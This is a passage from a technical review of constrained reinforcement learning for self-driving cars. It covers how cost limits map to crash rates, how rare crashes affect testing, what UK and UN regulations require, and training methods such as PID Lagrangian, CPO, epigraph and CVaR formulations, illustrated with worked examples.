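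Traffic rules can also be written as costs. Most of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed cover only basic rules, such as staying in the lane and obeying the speed limit. A simple lane cost penalises a car for carefully crossing the line to pass a broken-down van, while a speed-limit cost doesn't penalise driving at the limit in fog. Yan and colleagues build a safe-distance rule into the reward, which rewards speed only while the car keeps its distance. The car loses the same reward whether it is one metre too close or twenty, and the reward sets no limit on how often the car may break the rule.

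Separate limits for collisions, near misses and rule violations would stop a policy from trading one for another, but the designer would have to justify each limit.

### Three published formulations

| Study | Task and actions | Cost per step | Limit | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues | Crossing a junction; steering and acceleration | Predicted overlaps, weighted by speed and divided by the number of vehicles | 0.05 | Up to 25 seconds |
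| Liu and colleagues | Overtaking on a highway; steering and acceleration | Risk field, plus 5 for a collision and 5 for a lane violation | d, with no value given | 20 seconds |
| *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* | Avoiding an obstacle; steering only | 0 to 1, from the estimated future violation | 1.0 | Until the car reaches its target or fails |

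The limits of 1.0 and 0.05 can't be compared because they apply to different quantities, neither of which is a crash rate. Leng and colleagues used 0.05 for every constrained method they tested, and the share of left turns that ended in a collision was 2.8% for their own method and 17.4% and 38.4% for two established ones. We can't tell from collision rates alone whether some methods exceeded the limit or the limit itself allows many crashes.

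### What does a limit permit?

If each collision has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, a limit of 0.1 per 1 km episode allows one crash every 10 km. American police record roughly one crash per 500,000 miles (800,000 km) of driving, and matching that rate would require a limit of about 0.0000012. Episode length matters as much as the limit, so if each episode covers 2 km, a limit of 0.1 allows one crash every 20 km.

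Discounting changes the meaning of the limit again. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99, so at 0.1 seconds per step the effective horizon is about 10 seconds. If the crash risk is the same at every step, a discounted limit of 0.1 allows about one crash per 1,000 steps, which is one every 100 seconds, or every 1.4 km at 50 km/h.

The discount also gives later crashes less weight. A collision after 10 seconds counts as 0.37, and one after 30 seconds as 0.049. A policy that crashed 30 seconds into every trip would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.05, if the limit applied only to the expected cost at the start. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the horizon to 100 seconds, but the critic must then predict much further ahead.

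The number of decisions per second matters for the same reason. Leng and colleagues trained their policy at five decisions per second, where a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 20 seconds. They tested it at ten, where the same horizon would need a discount factor of about 0.995.

Short episodes keep discounting from making late crashes count for too little, but they can also end before a decision's consequences occur. If a bad merge causes a collision after 21 seconds, a 20-second episode records no collision. A policy can also stay safe by not moving until time runs out. Leng and colleagues therefore report a "frozen" rate, the share of runs in which the car neither crashes nor arrives within 25 seconds. For their method, it was 1.4% in left turns.

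### When crashes are too rare to count

Suppose the aim is to match the rate of one crash per 500,000 miles, and training measures cost in batches of 10,000 miles. If crashes occur independently, the chance that a batch contains none is

e^(−10,000/500,000) = e^(−0.02) = 0.98

The limit is 0.02 crashes per batch, but 98% of batches have no crashes and the rest have at least one, which is 50 times the limit. An algorithm that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier after each batch would lower it after every batch without a crash, then raise it sharply after a crash that may have been due to chance.

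Each of these batches is also very large by research standards. At 30 miles per hour and ten decisions per second, 10,000 miles takes 12 million steps. Liu and colleagues trained each policy for 300,000 steps, which is about eight hours of driving and less than 600 miles. Research policies crash often enough to learn from it only because they start out driving badly, often in difficult traffic.

Proving that a finished policy meets the target takes longer still. To have 95% confidence that the crash rate is no higher than one per 500,000 miles, a tester needs enough crash-free miles, n, that a car at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing them:

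e^(−n/500,000) = 0.05, so n = 500,000 × ln 20 ≈ 1.5 million miles

A car that just meets the target would therefore pass this test only 5% of the time, while a car ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time. A single crash raises the requirement to about 2.4 million miles. A software update may also make the earlier miles poor evidence about the new policy. Deaths occur about 1.2 times per 100 million miles in the United States, so the same calculation for deaths gives about 250 million miles.

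Small tests support much weaker conclusions. In the overtaking study, a simple rule-based driver had no crashes in 100 trials at any of three traffic densities, and no learned policy matched that record. But 100 trials without a crash could still happen with a crash rate of up to 3% per trial. If each trial covers about 600 metres, that could mean a crash every 20 km.

Researchers respond partly by constraining a proxy, such as close following, which is common enough to measure. But a lower proxy cost doesn't always mean fewer crashes. In medium traffic, Liu and colleagues found that a constrained method called CVPO had a lower average cost than another, SAC-Lag (16.3 versus 17.8), but cars using CVPO crashed in 45% of runs, compared with 18% for SAC-Lag. This may be because a crash ends the run, so a car that crashes early stops accumulating cost.

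The headway cost in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* has the same weakness, since a policy with a lower cost can crash more often. In light traffic, one stripped-down version of the new method had an average cost of 0.23 and crashed in 7% of runs, while a rival method had an average cost of 0.55 and crashed in 1%.

Accelerated testing counts collisions themselves but makes dangerous situations more frequent. Suppose another driver cuts in abruptly once every 1,000 miles, and the car crashes in one of every 500 such cases. The car then crashes once every 500,000 miles. A tester needs about 1,500 cut-ins without a crash to be 95% confident that the car crashes in no more than one in 500. Ordinary driving would take about 1.5 million miles to produce that many, but the tester can simulate only the cut-ins.

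The saving depends on knowing how often cut-ins happen. If they actually happen once every 300 miles, the real crash rate is one per 150,000 miles, and no number of simulated cut-ins will reveal the error. The simulated drivers must also behave like real ones, and the test misses any crash that begins in a way nobody thought to include. A policy trained in accelerated traffic may learn to drive too timidly on ordinary roads because it meets cut-ins constantly during training. The limit must also be converted, here from one crash per 500,000 miles to one per 500 cut-ins.

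### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

In published studies, the researchers choose the limit d, usually as a technical setting. Leng and colleagues list theirs, 0.05, in a table of training parameters, next to the learning rates. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms in a simulator, but on public roads the risk falls on people who had no part in choosing the limit.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government set the safety standard, within limits set by Parliament. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

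The UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety processes, run credible tests and present structured evidence that the system poses "no unreasonable risk". They must also monitor and report on its performance in service. The manufacturer therefore argues first for what is safe enough, and the authorities decide whether to accept that argument.

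National rules may add detail. China is preparing mandatory standards with more specific technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). At Level 3 a human must take over on request, whereas Level 4 systems need no human within their operating area.

Neither the British nor the UN standard gives a value for d. To derive one from the British Act, a company would first need the crash rate of careful and competent drivers. That rate should be lower than the average, because ordinary crash statistics also include drunk, tired and reckless drivers, but nobody records how much lower. The company would then have to decide which crashes count, how to weigh injuries against dents, and whether to include crashes that another driver caused. It would also have to divide the allowed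 crash rate among the planner, perception, brakes and everything else that can fail, and then convert the planner's share into a cost per episode.

Even a well-chosen average might not satisfy the law. British courts judge whether driving was careless by comparing it with what they would expect of a competent and careful driver in the circumstances. If a car hits a child whom such a driver would have seen and avoided, a low crash rate elsewhere doesn't make that driving careful. ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines "unreasonable risk" as risk judged unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts, and no formula for expected cost can settle that judgement.

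A numerical limit can still be useful as an engineering target and as part of the evidence. Monitoring cars in service could make it more useful, because companies could compare their proxy costs with actual crashes. Serious crashes are rare, so this comparison would need a large fleet, and it could begin only once the cars were on the road.

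## How is a constrained driving problem solved, and what goes wrong in training?

The usual way to train a policy under a cost limit is the primal-dual method, which updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ in turn. It needs little beyond ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the policy and λ can oscillate instead of converging, so the final policy may exceed the limit.

### One round of primal-dual training

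Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe a typical training procedure in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. In each round, the current policy first drives a batch of trips in the simulator while the algorithm records every state, action, reward and cost. The algorithm then estimates J_c as the average total cost per trip.

Two critics learn from the batch, one for future reward and one for future cost. The algorithm uses each critic to calculate an advantage, which is how much more reward (A_r) or cost (A_c) an action led to than the critic expected in that state. It then combines the two:

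A = A_r − λA_c

Suppose edging forward at a junction has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.02. With λ at 20, the combined advantage is 0.5 − 20 × 0.02 = 0.1, so the update makes edging forward more likely. Raising λ to 30 lowers the combined advantage to −0.1, and the update then makes edging forward less likely. Stooke and colleagues keep the reward and cost critics separate because λ can change quickly, and a single critic trained on r − λc would be out of date after each change.

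The next step is to update the policy, commonly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one batch can shift the probability of any action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that using the combined advantage in PPO requires only small code changes. Stooke and colleagues also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier would otherwise cause huge, destabilising updates. At λ = 33.3, this gives reward 3% of the weight and cost 97%.

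The multiplier update has the same form as the one shown earlier for the junction, with the batch's average cost in place of a single trip's:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier. For example, *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for how fast a racing car rotates and another for how far it slides sideways.

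### The junction, one update at a time

Training can go wrong at the junction with two driving styles, where the limit is 0.05 and the best policy switches from always assertive to always cautious when λ passes 33.3. Suppose the step size is 40, λ starts at 30, and each policy update finds the exact best policy for the current λ.

| λ | Best policy | Expected cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
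| 30.0 | always assertive | 0.20 | +6.0 |
| 36.0 | always cautious | 0.02 | −1.2 |
| 34.8 | always cautious | 0.02 | −1.2 |
| 33.6 | always cautious | 0.02 | −1.2 |
| 32.4 | always assertive | 0.20 | +6.0 |
| 38.4 | always cautious | 0.02 | −1.2 |

From 32.4 onwards, the multiplier repeats the same six values: 32.4, 38.4, 37.2, 36.0, 34.8 and 33.6. One policy in each cycle is assertive and five are cautious, so the average cost is (0.20 + 5 × 0.02)/6 = 0.05. This average equals the limit, although no single policy in the cycle has that cost.

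If training stops at a random point in the cycle, the last policy has a one in six chance of being always assertive, at four times the limit. Otherwise it is always cautious, which is safe but earns 4 per trip when 5 is possible. A smaller step size doesn't help. With a step of 4, λ stays closer to 33.3, but the policy still switches between the same two extremes. The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues could use such a cycle because λ kept changing after training, but here the car keeps the last policy.

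Many convergence proofs avoid the problem by analysing a policy that nobody normally deploys. For example, *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) proves its result for a policy picked at random from all those produced in training, so its expected cost is the average of their costs. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that this requires storing every policy, and that any one of them may significantly violate the limit.

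### Guarantees for the last policy

One remedy is an entropy bonus, extra reward for keeping choices random. The policy then changes smoothly as λ rises. At the junction, with a bonus weight of 1, the best share of assertive trips is 65% at λ = 30 and falls to one in six at λ = 42.3. With the same step size of 40, λ settles at 42.3, and the last policy itself meets the limit.

The bonus also encourages randomness where it isn't useful, such as when steering along an empty road. A smaller bonus does less harm but makes the policy switch more abruptly, so λ needs smaller steps. The benefit is also lost if testers switch off the randomness so that the car always takes its most likely action. A car that should be assertive on one trip in six will then be cautious on every trip.

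Lu and colleagues combine an entropy bonus with a term that steadies λ, and prove that the last policy comes within any chosen error ε of the best reward and of meeting the limit. On a constrained problem with two actions, an older primal-dual method kept oscillating, while a version of their method converged without violating the constraint. Their proof does not assume, as most earlier ones did, that training can start from every possible state, which for a car would include the instant before a crash. However, the number of updates in its bound grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error can take about 11 times as many. The proof also covers only simple classes of policy, not the deep networks that driving studies use.

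In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) note that training against a slightly stricter limit can keep the last policy within the real limit, but with some loss of reward.

### Overshoot and PID control

Each batch changes a neural network only a little, so the network doesn't jump to the best policy for each λ. This smooths out the jumps but introduces a delay.

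Suppose the share of assertive trips can change by only 10 percentage points per update. The car starts out always cautious, with λ at 30, and becomes more assertive for five updates. By the time λ passes 33.3, the car is assertive on 50% of trips, at a cost of 0.11. The share then starts to fall, but the cost is still above the limit, so λ keeps rising for three more updates. It peaks at 37.7, when the share is down to 20%. By then λ is too high, and the car becomes fully cautious before the cycle starts again.

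Stooke and colleagues explain this in terms of control engineering. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. It keeps rising after cost has peaked, until cost returns to the limit. They saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals while avoiding hazards.

Their remedy is to add the two other parts of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

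λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the latest cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous batch, or zero if cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative parts. The proportional part responds to a violation immediately and stops when the violation ends. The derivative part responds while cost is still rising towards the limit.

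In the gradual junction example, the plain method (K_I = 40) keeps swinging between 0% and 40% assertive trips after its first overshoot. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 100 cuts the first peak from 50% to 40%, and the share of assertive trips then stays between 10% and 30%. But PID control can't remove the cycle in the table, because every value of λ there leads to one extreme or the other.

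In Safety Gym, proportional control removed most of the oscillation while keeping reward high. Raising only the integral gain, K_I, also removed it, but λ then jumped between extremes and reward fell. In one task, derivative control prevented overshoot where proportional and integral control had not.

The main drawback is that the designer now has three constants to tune, and their best values depend on the scale of the reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the constants must also be 10 times larger. Stooke and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part.

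Later results are less clear. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and a plain Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In one task with a simulated car, the mean cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the 99th percentile was 83 with PID and 64 without. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more general controller, which includes PID as a special case and also estimates disturbances. Its tests were all in simulation.

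### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method, CPO, that calculates a new multiplier at every update instead of keeping a running total. CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that keep the estimated cost within d and stay close to the old policy. Policies count as close if they are inside a "trust region", where the average change in action probabilities, measured by the KL divergence, is at most δ.

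Suppose the trust region at the junction allows a change of 10 percentage points per update. With exact estimates, CPO would go from always cautious to assertive 10% of the time, then to one time in six (about 17%). It would stop there because going further would break the limit.

When the policy is a neural network, CPO approximates reward and cost as linear near the current policy, solves that simpler problem, and shrinks the step if the result fails a check against the sampled data. If no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, CPO uses that update only to reduce cost.

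CPO also comes with a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's next action causes in any state. For driving, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the excess can be as large as 44, but if each collision costs 1 and ends the trip, no trip can cost more than 1 anyway. Reducing the possible excess to 0.05 would require a δ of about one billionth, and each update would then barely change the policy. The bounds in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO, depend on γ in the same way. Like CPO's, they also don't account for errors in estimating cost from a limited batch.

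In practice CPO does much better than its bound. Achiam and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that had to circle within a safe area or collect apples while avoiding bombs, and cost went almost directly to the limit. A primal-dual baseline usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In one task the baseline seemed safe until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th update, and cost then rose faster than the multiplier could increase. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce reward.

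CPO had no advantage in a later Safety Gym comparison cited by Stooke and colleagues, in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better. CPO is also harder to implement and takes more computation per update.

### Penalties and barriers

The fixed penalties discussed earlier charged for all cost, including cost within the limit. An exact penalty charges only for the excess:

score = J − κ max(0, J_c − d)

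At the junction, for any weight κ above 33.3, the best policy is to drive assertively on one trip in six, provided the policy can randomise. The designer no longer needs a precise weight, only one that is high enough. But the penalty switches on abruptly at the limit, so small errors in the measured cost can flip the update between increasing reward and reducing cost.

*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tested P3O, a method of this type, on a simulated racing task with a cost limit of 25. P3O met the limit at the easiest level, but at the next level its cost reached 133. PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and a PID method also failed on the harder levels, so the result isn't evidence against penalties in particular. All four methods used default settings and trained for only a million steps.

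The augmented Lagrangian keeps the multiplier and adds a penalty on the square of the violation:

score = J − λ(J_c − d) − (ρ/2)(J_c − d)²

With ρ = 200 and λ = 30, the best policy at the junction is assertive on 26% of trips, which gives a cost J_c of 0.067. The update λ ← λ + ρ(J_c − d) then raises λ to 33.3, and the next policy is assertive on exactly one trip in six. Real training is never this exact, but the squared term steadies it much as proportional control does. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the squared term to steady multipliers that vary by state, which oscillate even more than a single multiplier. Stooke and colleagues warn that the term also introduces the curvature of the cost function, which can counteract the damping.

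A barrier method adds μ log(d − J_c) to the reward. This term falls towards minus infinity as cost approaches the limit, which keeps the policy below the limit. At the junction with μ = 0.5, the best policy has a cost of 0.035 and a reward of 4.5. Reducing μ to 0.1 raises the cost to 0.047 and the reward to 4.9, but any positive μ leaves some of the allowance unused. A more serious problem is that the logarithm is undefined when cost is above the limit. An untrained policy usually starts there, and a single unlucky batch can put a good one there too.

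### The epigraph form

So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the multiplier with a budget. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, apply the idea to a car that must follow a planned path without hitting anything. Let V_l be the total tracking error for the trip and V_h the worst safety violation at any moment, where zero or less is safe. For a given error budget z, the policy minimises

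max(V_h, V_l − z)

If the result is zero or less, the car can stay safe within the budget. A search then finds the smallest z for which this is true.

Suppose a parked car blocks the path. Staying on the path has a tracking error of 2 but a violation of 0.5, while swerving has an error of 6 and a violation of −0.2. With a budget of 3, staying on the path scores max(0.5, −1) = 0.5 and swerving scores max(−0.2, 3) = 3. Even the lower score is above zero, so the budget is too small. With a budget of 6, swerving scores 0 and is safe.

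In training, the policy receives z as an input and learns to drive with many budgets. On the road, the car searches for the right budget at every step, using a critic that predicts V_h. An error in that critic can make the budget too tight for a safe manoeuvre, so Yang and colleagues add a small safety margin.

The advantage is that no growing multiplier scales the updates. In the Lagrangian form that Yang and colleagues use as a contrast, λ rises after each violation and never falls, and the policy updates grow with it. That form is harsher than the primal-dual method above, in which λ falls when the constraint is met with a margin.

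### Results in driving

Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020) adapted CPO in an early driving study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*. They ran four learners at once from different starting points. If a learner's data led to an update with no solution, the algorithm left that data out of the policy update but still used it to train the critics.

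The first task was to keep a simulated car in a 3-metre lane at 50 km/h. With the new method, the car stayed in the lane throughout training in all five runs, whereas with ordinary PPO it left the lane several times. The new method also learned about 35% faster than CPO. In the second task, one policy controlled three vehicles crossing a junction on fixed paths. The new method reached the highest possible return after about 800 rounds, while CPO needed 1,400 to reach a slightly lower one.

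Each collision at the junction added 50 to the cost, and the limit was 5, so the limit allowed roughly one collision in every ten runs, or more after discounting. PPO, which had no limit, ended with a cost of about 30. The constraint therefore worked, but it allowed far too many collisions for a real road. The policy also controlled every vehicle, so it had no human drivers to predict.

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns traffic rules into costs and trains with a multiplier. Its best version had 45% fewer collisions than plain PPO, but the rate was still high, at 0.143 per time step. One of the methods it was compared with stayed safe mainly by hardly moving.

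Yang and colleagues compared the epigraph method with two Lagrangian methods, PPO-Lagrangian and DDPG-Lagrangian (DDPG is an algorithm that learns a single action for each state instead of probabilities over actions). The car had to change lanes, overtake or cross a junction, starting at 60 to 90 km/h, with one parked and one moving vehicle in the way. Each method trained for 100,000 rounds. The updates of both Lagrangian methods varied greatly in size, and their tracking error and safety kept oscillating, while the epigraph method improved more steadily.

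The researchers then ran vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which connect real vehicle hardware to simulated traffic. They added a conventional controller that involves no learning. The table gives the tracking cost for each of six fixed scenarios (lower is better) and whether the car stayed safe.

| Scenario | Epigraph | PPO-Lagrangian | DDPG-Lagrangian | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change 1 | 5.67, safe | 5.79, unsafe | 8.54, safe | 6.72, safe |
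| Lane change 2 | 5.23, safe | 6.54, safe | 8.43, safe | 6.58, safe |
| Overtaking 1 | 4.86, safe | 0.93, unsafe | 11.94, unsafe | 8.75, unsafe |
| Overtaking 2 | 4.53, safe | 1.92, safe | 12.56, safe | 9.40, safe |
| Junction, straight on | 2.94, safe | 2.79, unsafe | 8.80, safe | 9.37, unsafe |
| Junction, left turn | 3.71, safe | 11.64, unsafe | 9.76, unsafe | 6.97, safe |

The epigraph policy was safe in all six scenarios, PPO-Lagrangian in two, and the other two controllers in four each. PPO-Lagrangian had a very low tracking cost in the first overtaking test because it followed its path into the parked car. In the second overtaking test, it was safe and tracked the path better than the epigraph policy.

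This is weak evidence for a general ranking of the methods, because each was trained from a single random seed and drove each scenario only once in the comparison. A different seed might have produced a PPO-Lagrangian policy that avoids parked cars. Even if the six scenarios were a random sample of traffic, six safe runs would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%. The tests also assumed that the other vehicles reported their positions by radio with no delay or lost messages. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but the 39% calculation is not theirs.

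### Safety during training and afterwards

CPO is designed to keep every policy during training from exceeding the limit by much, which matters when a robot learns in a factory or a car learns on the road. The primal-dual method guarantees, at most, a safe policy at the end of training.

For cars, how the final policy drives usually matters more than how many crashes happen in training, because nearly all of those crashes are simulated. At 0.05 seconds per step, the lane-change and overtaking training in Yang and colleagues' study amounts to about ten years of driving for each method, which no one could let an untrained policy do on a road.

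In simulation, another simple remedy for oscillation is to save many policies, test them all and keep a good one. The chosen policy then needs a second test on new trips, because it may have done well in the first by chance. Suppose 20 saved policies each have a true crash rate of 6% per trip, and each drives 100 test trips. There is a 69% chance that at least one of them crashes no more than twice, giving it a measured crash rate of 2% or less.

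The harder problem is that the simulator may be wrong. Constrained training usually pushes cost up to the limit, which leaves no margin for error. If assertive driving at the junction has a true cost of 0.25 instead of the simulated 0.20, a car that drives assertively on one trip in six has an expected cost of 0.058, about 17% over the limit. The multiplier can't correct this after training ends.

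Yang and colleagues suggest varying the simulated car's mass and tyre stiffness during training, so that the policy learns to handle a range of vehicles, or correcting the simulator with real driving data. Both methods address how the car moves, but other drivers are harder to model. Continuing to train on real roads would correct errors in modelling both the car and other drivers, but each intermediate policy would then have to be safe.

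## Does a limit on average cost keep every journey safe?

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost even when some of its trips far exceed it. At the junction with a limit of 0.05, the best policy drove assertively on one trip in six, at an expected cost of 0.20, and the cautious trips offset this. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, object that such a limit allows any particular starting situation to be unsafe, and that the average doesn't reveal which ones are. Suppose 90% of trips are in clear weather with a crash risk of 0.1%, and 10% are in snow with a risk of 4%. The average risk is 0.49%, which meets a limit of 0.5%, but the risk in snow is eight times the limit.

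Trips that start alike can also turn out very differently. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 on 90 trips out of 100 and 100 on the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25. Primal-dual training wouldn't correct the policy, because the multiplier responds only to the mean.

### Four ways to write the limit

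In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint, four of which cover the main options. To see how they differ, suppose that each 0.1-second step costs 1 if the car is dangerously close to another vehicle and 0.2 if it is slightly too close. One policy tailgates dangerously for a second on 2% of trips, at a cost of 10, and incurs no cost on the rest. A steadier policy gets slightly too close for one step on every trip. Without discounting, both have a mean cost of 0.2 per trip.

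| Formulation | What must stay within the limit | Tailgating policy | Steadier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | Average total cost per trip | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Joint chance constraint | Probability that a trip includes any unsafe state (here, a step with a cost of 1) | 0.02 | 0 |
| Almost-sure cumulative limit | Total cost of every trip | up to 10 | 0.2 |
| Almost-sure limit at each step | Cost of every step | up to 1 | 0.2 |

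"Almost sure" means with probability 1. If the limit is 0.25 in each row, both policies satisfy the expected-cost limit and the chance constraint, but only the steadier policy satisfies the two almost-sure limits.

The almost-sure cumulative limit is stricter than the expected cumulative limit, because if every trip has a total cost of at most 0.25, the average is also at most 0.25. It is also stricter than applying the same limit to each step. Costs can't be negative, so no step can exceed 0.25 if the trip's total doesn't. But a car could incur 0.25 at each of 100 steps, for a total of 25, and still satisfy the per-step limit.

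The comparison between chance constraints and expected cost is less obvious. It relies on the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

P(unsafe at any step) ≤ Σ P(unsafe at step t) = E[number of unsafe steps]

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of trips contain one. But a policy can meet that 5% limit with a much higher expected number. The tailgating policy has an unsafe step on 2% of trips, and because each of those trips contains ten, its expected number is 0.2. Joint chance constraints are hard to solve directly, and Wachi and colleagues describe the expected number of unsafe steps as a cautious substitute.

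So a limit on average cost isn't always weaker than a chance constraint. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, the undiscounted expected cost is the probability of a collision, so limiting it is a chance constraint. The average can still conceal a higher risk for some people, such as those travelling in snow. For graded costs, such as closeness to obstacles or the severity of a crash, it can also conceal how bad the worst trips are.

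### Turning a total into a rule for each step

A limit on a trip's total cost can become a limit on each step if the car keeps track of what remains of its allowance. Call the remaining budget η. It starts at the limit d, and after each step

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ) / γ

The trip's discounted total stays within d exactly when no step costs more than the budget remaining at that moment. With a limit of 1, no discounting, and steps that cost 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the budget before each step is 1, 0.6 and 0.3. The third step costs more than the remaining 0.3, and the total of 1.2 exceeds the limit. With discounting, dividing the remaining budget by γ makes it grow, since later costs count for less.

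The policy needs the remaining budget as an input, so methods such as *Saute RL* add it to the state. A car that has had several close calls can then drive more cautiously than one in the same traffic that has had none. But if a car nears its destination with most of its budget left, the constraint gives it no reason to avoid using the rest.

### The worst tenth of trips

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between limiting the average and limiting every trip. It is the average cost of the worst trips, for example the costliest 10%. For the tailgating policy, the worst tenth consists of the 2% of trips that cost 10 and another 8% that cost nothing:

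CVaR = (0.02 × 10 + 0.08 × 0) / 0.1 = 2

The steadier policy has a CVaR of 0.2. A CVaR limit of 1 would therefore rule out tailgating, even though the two policies have the same mean cost.

A simpler measure, value at risk, is the lowest cost that at most a tenth of trips exceed. The tailgating policy has a value at risk of 0 and the steadier one 0.2, so the tailgating policy ranks as safer. A limit on value at risk is a chance constraint in another form. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses CVaR instead because value at risk does not measure how severe the worst losses are.

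To train with CVaR, researchers can use a standard formula for it. If C is the cost of a trip and α is the share of trips to average over, then

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / α }

For any fixed ν this is an ordinary average, so an algorithm can adjust ν alongside the policy and the multiplier. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed algorithms for both CVaR and chance constraints. CVaR adds little when the only cost is 1 for a collision that ends the trip, because if fewer than 10% of trips end that way, the CVaR of the worst tenth is ten times the collision rate.

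Tetteh and Fleming measured the costliest tenth of runs for five standard algorithms in Safety-Gymnasium, a newer version of Safety Gym. On three navigation tasks with a mean cost limit of 25, these runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies had also exceeded the limit on mean cost, so their results don't show that limiting only the average caused the high costs. The exception was CPO on one task, where the mean cost was 19 but the costliest tenth of runs averaged 139 and accounted for about 73% of the total cost. CPO also earned a return of only 2.9 on that task, while three of the other algorithms earned about 25.

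Stricter constraints did not solve the problem on that task. Tetteh and Fleming tried remaining budgets, a critic that predicts the whole distribution of future cost, and two other approaches. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of runs still had a cost above about 130. On simulated running robots with a speed limit, however, several methods, including an ordinary Lagrangian method trained with a lower cost limit, kept their return and brought the worst tenth of runs within the original cost limit. The researchers suggest that this works only if the robot can regularly complete runs that are both safe and rewarding, which it rarely did among dense hazards. They did not test driving, but a junction with heavy traffic might pose the same difficulty.

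### When a collision is already unavoidable

Even a rule that applies at every step can take effect too late to prevent a collision. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The car can slow down by at most 10 metres per second every second, so from speed v it needs at least v²/20 metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, that is 20 metres.

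Suppose the obstacle is 15 metres away. After another 0.1 seconds at full speed, the car will still be 13 metres from it, so the car satisfies a rule against collisions now and at the next step. But even if it immediately brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 10 × 15) = 10 metres per second.

The feasible set contains the states from which some policy can keep the car safe for ever. In this example, it contains every state in which the gap is at least v²/20. The set depends on the brakes, the road and the traffic. Ma and colleagues assume half the braking power in a similar example, which raises the gap needed at 20 metres per second from 20 metres to 40 metres.

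To define the set for any task, let h(s) measure the safety violation in state s, with zero or less meaning safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the usual definition:

V(s) = min over policies of { max over future steps of h(sₜ) }

A state is feasible if V(s) ≤ 0. For the braking car, h is minus the gap, and V is v²/20 minus the gap. At 20 metres per second, V is +5 when the obstacle is 15 metres away, so even the best driver would need five more metres to stop. When the obstacle is 30 metres away, V is −10, so the car can stop with ten metres to spare. This method of finding which states can stay safe is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

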